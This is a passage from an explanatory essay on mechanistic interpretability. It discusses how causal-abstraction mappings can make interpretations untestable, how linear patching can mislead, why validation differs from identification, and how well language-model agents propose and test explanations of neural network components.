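- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
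- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The middle assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer has lost no information about the input, its activation identifies the input uniquely, so a sufficiently complicated φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved, the algorithm's output after the swap, and an activation that would make the network produce the same output. The agreement then comes from φ, although the researcher attributes it to the network.

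The last assumption turned out to be unnecessary in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained complicated mappings for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The mappings reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. On another task, which asks whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, the mappings reached over 80% for a random network.

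The theorem is a serious problem for testability. If every algorithm for the task passes, the claim that "there is some mapping under which this network runs this algorithm" rules out none of them, even though it sounds empirical and a researcher can spend weeks testing it with interventions. Philosophers had a similar worry about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), they had presumed that stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would keep the idea from becoming trivial. Causal requirements don't prevent this when the mappings are unrestricted.

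### Restricting the mapping

If φ is limited to rotations or other linear functions, an interpretation can fail the test. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly, in which case a correct interpretation may fail.

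A linear mapping can still support a false interpretation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that uses one direction to choose between "is" and "are". Its activations also differ between male and female subjects along another direction, which plays no part in that choice. Suppose an activation is (gender, number), where a positive second value leads to "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). The model correctly continues both with "is". Patching from the second phrase into the first, along the direction halfway between the two axes, gives (0, 2), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender therefore seems to control whether the verb is plural.

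A simple check would expose this mistake, because the model outputs "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. A false algorithm that agrees with the model's normal answers would be harder to catch. The paper reports that a standard search method found such spurious features with linear mappings in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Checking for dormant directions would not be enough, because here, unlike in the copying network, the model normally uses the direction that changes the output.

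Another useful restriction is to test the mapping on inputs that differ enough from the training inputs. The complicated mappings of 2025 worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A mapping that has memorised facts about particular names should fail this test, but one that has found how the network represents word order should pass. But Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction passed a similar test, so this restriction isn't sufficient either.

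Researchers can also use networks with random weights as null models, and run the same search on algorithms they believe to be wrong. Finally, they can look for evidence that doesn't come from the search. Makelov and colleagues identified the earlier heads that write to their successful direction in the residual stream, and showed that this direction closely resembles the one the later heads' attention is most sensitive to.

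These restrictions make a claim testable again by giving it more ways to fail, provided the researcher chooses them before seeing which mapping works. None of them guarantees that a successful interpretation is true.

### Validation and identification

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened. To *identify* a mechanism, they also need a reason to think that only this mechanism would have produced the result. Patching, for example, identifies a route through a network only if the patch does not activate another route. Interpreting a sparse autoencoder's features as the network's own building blocks assumes that the network has one natural set of them. Leask and co-authors found that about a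 third of a larger autoencoder's features were missing from a smaller one, which casts doubt on that assumption.

Economists who make causal claims normally state the assumptions behind them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same in a numbered section, and to say how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false. For each main assumption, they also ask for a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what would count against it.

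To show that this is needed, they audited two sets of papers. One person rated the first set, which contained 10 deliberately chosen papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two issues, and three did so partly. The other two were about the failures of such scores.

Two people rated the second set of 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and they judged that 19 or 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the raters saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so the first result shows only that the abstracts didn't mention a section on assumptions. Agreement was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether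 it made the substitution. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but vague rating rules would also lower agreement.

Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions of other work are also unreliable. They report that Makelov and colleagues patched the correct direction for a known feature and then got the same effect from a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. That description resembles the copying network, but in GPT-2 the misleading direction combined a disconnected part with a nearly dormant one, and the faithful direction was elsewhere. Lin and Liu also say Makelov and colleagues assumed that the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, but the experiments tested that assumption. The audit gives the paper only partial credit for falsifiability, although the paper states which result would count against an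 illusion. Lin and Liu fault the original study of indirect object identification for never addressing a concern that they say Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

The central argument doesn't depend on the audits, because a patching score cannot show that no other route was active, however many papers admit this. Listing the assumption that no other route was active wouldn't make it true, but readers would know which experiment to ask for. For example, a researcher who wrote "we assume that this patch does not activate a dormant route" would have a good reason to patch the entire layer as well.

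### Could several interpretations be right?

Some researchers doubt that a network must have a single correct interpretation. Wu and colleagues compare the copying network to the formula x − x + x, which one can read as copying x in two ways. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They also consider the pragmatic view that a useful explanation is good enough.

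This reply works for interpretations that agree about every possible experiment on the network. If rotating a hidden layer turns one description into another, and both predict the same result for every input and intervention, choosing between them would teach us nothing more about the network. Interpretations can also be compatible because they describe different levels of detail, or because the network performs a step twice. In the XOR network, some of the 159 matches may be duplicates of this kind.

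The pragmatic view doesn't work for rival interpretations that predict different results for an experiment nobody has run. The neuron in the translation system can't detect only doctors and also detect only men. Either interpretation might help predict translations of sentences like those in the training data, but an auditor who wants to know whether the system assumes that doctors are men would get opposite answers from them. Anyone who takes the pragmatic view therefore needs to state what the interpretation is for, including the new situations in which people will rely on it.

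Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to specify it. They change parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then check whether the two networks' activations differ more from each other than from those of their own altered versions. They tried this on transformers built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, different algorithms that sorted the list scored 0.43 with one another on average, but 0.01 with algorithms that counted. On indirect object identification, pairs of models within the Pythia and GPT-2 families scored 0.73 and 0.92 respectively, while pairs from different families scored 0.13, consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

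A high score could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but it would not show what either model is doing. If researchers don't know whether a neuron in the small model detects doctors or men, finding that the large model works the same way won't resolve the question.

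## Can AI systems form and test interpretations?

Language models can easily propose many interpretations of neural networks, and some can now design and run experiments to test them. So far they have been better at proposing interpretations than at testing them.

The easiest interpretations to automate are short descriptions of what activates a neuron or sparse feature, such as "days of the week". Their variables are simple to state, with the text shown to the network as the independent variable and the resulting activation as the dependent variable.

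### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the method in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. As the *explainer*, GPT-4 received the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly, and wrote a short description. As the *simulator*, it received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Correlation ignores overall scale, so if the simulator predicts 10 for "cat" and 0 for every other word, it gets a perfect score even if the real activations are 5 and 0.

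Bills and co-authors also defined a more demanding *ablation score*:

1 − D_sim / D_avg

D_sim is how far the network's output probabilities move when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's real activations, and D_avg is how far they move when the neuron's average activation replaces them. If these are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation.

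According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the method produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on how the neurons responded.

The team also started with random directions in activation space and, for each one, alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it better. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. This is a reasonable way to find directions that people can describe, but it gives no evidence that the network uses them.

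### A neuron can fire without having an effect

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all the words and phrases that fit it, and on no others. Neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fit. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

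A description could score highly despite such errors because Bills and co-authors calculated scores on only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. If 2001 appears in one text in a thousand, the five random texts have only a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing phrases that fit the description. They counted any activation above zero as a response, which is somewhat harsh because a neuron may respond strongly to days of the week and faintly to much else.

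In their other test, Huang and colleagues changed neurons' activations. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They never found a single neuron that could change the model's behaviour in this way, so they intervened on groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Groups chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect.

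This doesn't refute what the descriptions claim about when neurons fire. OpenAI had acknowledged that they didn't cover the neurons' downstream effects. A neuron that responds to full stops, for example, might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. But using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked little better than choosing at random.

Many descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". The independent variable is undefined if nobody can tell whether a mention of lasagne counts.

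Researchers have since made scoring stricter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write descriptions and test each other's on separate articles. The test texts include both weak and strong activations, and "harder negatives", in which a similar feature is active but the described one is not. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a check for whether a description also fits unrelated features. A good score is still limited evidence, because features of random networks can score well too.

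Other systems describe a feature's effects as well as the inputs that activate it. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to text about cats and makes the model's output more affectionate. Neither "cats" nor "cuteness" alone would fully describe this feature.

### An agent at work

An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, read the results and choose its next step. MAIA, an early agent for interpretability, studied neurons in image networks by generating and editing pictures and checking which ones activated each neuron.

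In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of known circuits. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and use the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate activation into the output tokens it would make most likely. In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses that might explain them, and chose experiments, stating the purpose of each. It stopped when it gave a final hypothesis, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

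In one run, the agent examined an attention head from GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. The head attended mostly to the recipient's name. The agent's hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whichever person isn't acting, and that it finds the first person mentioned if that person isn't acting. Proposing possible explanations like these is abduction, and the list is sensible.

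The experiments were less careful. To check whether the order of names matters, the agent wrote "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" and another sentence of the same form. Both mention the recipient first, so the last two hypotheses predict the same result. Some sentences meant to test other verbs, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", happened to mention the other person second, so the two hypotheses predict different results for them. The agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients and added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had addressed.

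### Does matching the experts mean being right?

Haklay and colleagues scored the agent against six published circuit analyses. Another model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published description. The agent did fairly well but usually did not fully agree with the published analyses. It also did not consistently outperform a one-shot system, in which Claude wrote its descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of results.

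The matching was lenient because GPT-5 had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from. The greater-than task had two, one for a group of attention heads and one for a group of ordinary neuron layers, so knowing the type of component would almost be enough to pick the right description.

Haklay and colleagues found more serious problems with using published accounts as the standard:

- The published account may be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received its highest attention only 42% of the time.
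- A comparison of conclusions ignores how the agent reached them, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful experiment.
- The agent may already know the answer. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads in the circuit for indirect object identification from memory, along with their roles. It did not recognise a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but often guessed roughly how it worked.

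To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed the real experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, but hardly changed below that. The agent therefore relied on more than memory, but it could still have recalled the hypothesis and needed the experiments only to be compatible with it.

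They also proposed a measure that needs no published account. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. This measure tests only the groupings, so an agent could put the right heads together and still describe all of them incorrectly.

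### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so that the agent could not rely on memory and its explanations were not judged against doubtful standards. Their agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and plans an intervention. The plan must state which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. If the hypothesis fails, HYVE proposes another, up to three in total.

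The table shows the results with four underlying models. "Role" means choosing the correct category out of five, and always choosing the most common one would be correct 44% of the time. Human raters judged the soundness of the test plans for 17 of the 163 components.

| Model | Role correct | Quality of description (0–1) | Overall task correct | Soundness of test plan (0–2) | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
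| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

For the three stronger models, nearly all the initial hypotheses followed from the observations. Most failures came later, in the testing. In one case, the agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the component and ablate one neuron, and predicted that performance would get worse. But the same result would be expected if the component used only the current word, as this one did.

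Newer models probably write fewer programs that crash, but choosing an uninformative experiment is a different kind of mistake and can go unnoticed. In another comparison, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HYVE did with the same model (76.7%), but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

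Tests mattered more in a naturally trained model. In a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, some components seem to promote the right answer, but intervening on them makes little difference. HYVE explained 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude, but only 1 with Gemini, which often mistook such components for causes of the answer.

### Refining a description

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system with two parts. The first searches for features that distinguish groups of texts, such as Spanish from other languages. The second starts from a description of a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the activations. It scores the description on seven measures, including how well a language model can use the description to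 pick out activating texts and how far apart the two sets of activations are. It then revises the description based on the weakest score.

They compared the original one-shot description with up to four revisions and recorded which ranked first.

| Model | Features | Original ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
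| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These figures don't support Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's conclusion that revision consistently improves descriptions. If the original and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. Revisions came first about that often for Gemini and Claude, but much less often for GPT-4o mini, so its original descriptions did better than its average revision. The study also used the same seven measures to guide the revisions and to pick the winner. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

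One of the case studies shows how noisy the measures can be. The original description of a feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the feature responds to informal French. All four revisions improved on this by including the French, but two of them, worded almost identically, got opposite results. The texts that should have activated the feature did so 2.24 standard deviations more strongly than the other texts for one revision, and 0.72 standard deviations less strongly for the other. Such a large difference presumably came from the choice of test texts.

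The evidence for the search for features is more convincing. In a network designed to have few connections, the search found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as detecting quotation marks. It took less than two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher.

### Do agents look for refuting cases?

Agents look for refuting cases, especially when their instructions require it. Haklay and colleagues ask in their prompt for experiments that "refine or falsify" the hypotheses, and they make patching mandatory. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model's job is to refute an interpretation. If a feature supposedly detects reasoning, the model writes texts that contain no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that might not activate it.

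Agents sometimes keep an interpretation even after finding a case that refutes it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. For the concept "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), realised that the feature responded to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model submitted one that was more active on its English control sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, submitted a feature for clinical symptoms even though its activation was 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, a response the agent dismissed as negligible.

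Tests on texts the agents had not seen revealed further mistakes. Some supposed Portuguese features were inactive on ordinary Portuguese sentences but active on an English warranty statement. Overall, the best agent still distinguished the concepts from similar texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 against 98.9.

The agents did much worse on steering, where the best scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. Tan and colleagues regard this as a weakness in causal validation. But the agents' tool measured only activations, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features known to steer well. The gap shows that activations are a poor guide to steering, but it provides little evidence about how agents would perform if they could test steering themselves.

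Access to a network's internals doesn't automatically make an agent better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for providing this access, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), gave agents no clear gains.

### The more hypotheses, the more false findings

Automated testing is cheap enough that an agent can try many hypotheses and report the one that does best. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, for example, costs about $6 per 1,000 features with GPT-4o mini. If each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of n false hypotheses passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for 5 hypotheses, 64% for 20 and 98% for 80. In Tan and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 compared an average of 80 candidate features per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 about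 14.

Testing a large collection of features creates a similar problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 descriptions are right, and a test accepts 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 80 right descriptions and 45 wrong ones, so 36% of those it accepts are wrong. This share is the *false discovery rate*. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that neither scoring descriptions nor intervening on thousands of features controls it.

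Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries when searching for features. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with q × k/m, where q is the average share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its own limit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando set q at a strict 0.1%. However, the correction deals only with chance. A language model checked whether 2,453 candidate features for Romance languages were specific and relevant, and kept 18.

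Their system makes no such correction when it chooses between revisions of a description. Each revision responds to the latest failures, so it may fit the texts already tried better without describing other texts any more accurately. HYVE has a related weakness. If all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and uses it in the final account. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed or incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

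*Mechanist* (2026) has a separate agent check supported findings by repeating them with other methods, datasets or models. This is a good safeguard if the repetition can fail for reasons the first agent didn't anticipate. A simpler safeguard is to set some texts aside, let the agent try any number of hypotheses on the rest, and test only its final choice on the texts set aside. A false hypothesis then has only one chance to pass by luck, however many the agent tried before it. The agent's log should also record how many hypotheses it tried. This count is easier to get from a program than from a person, who may forget discarded ideas.
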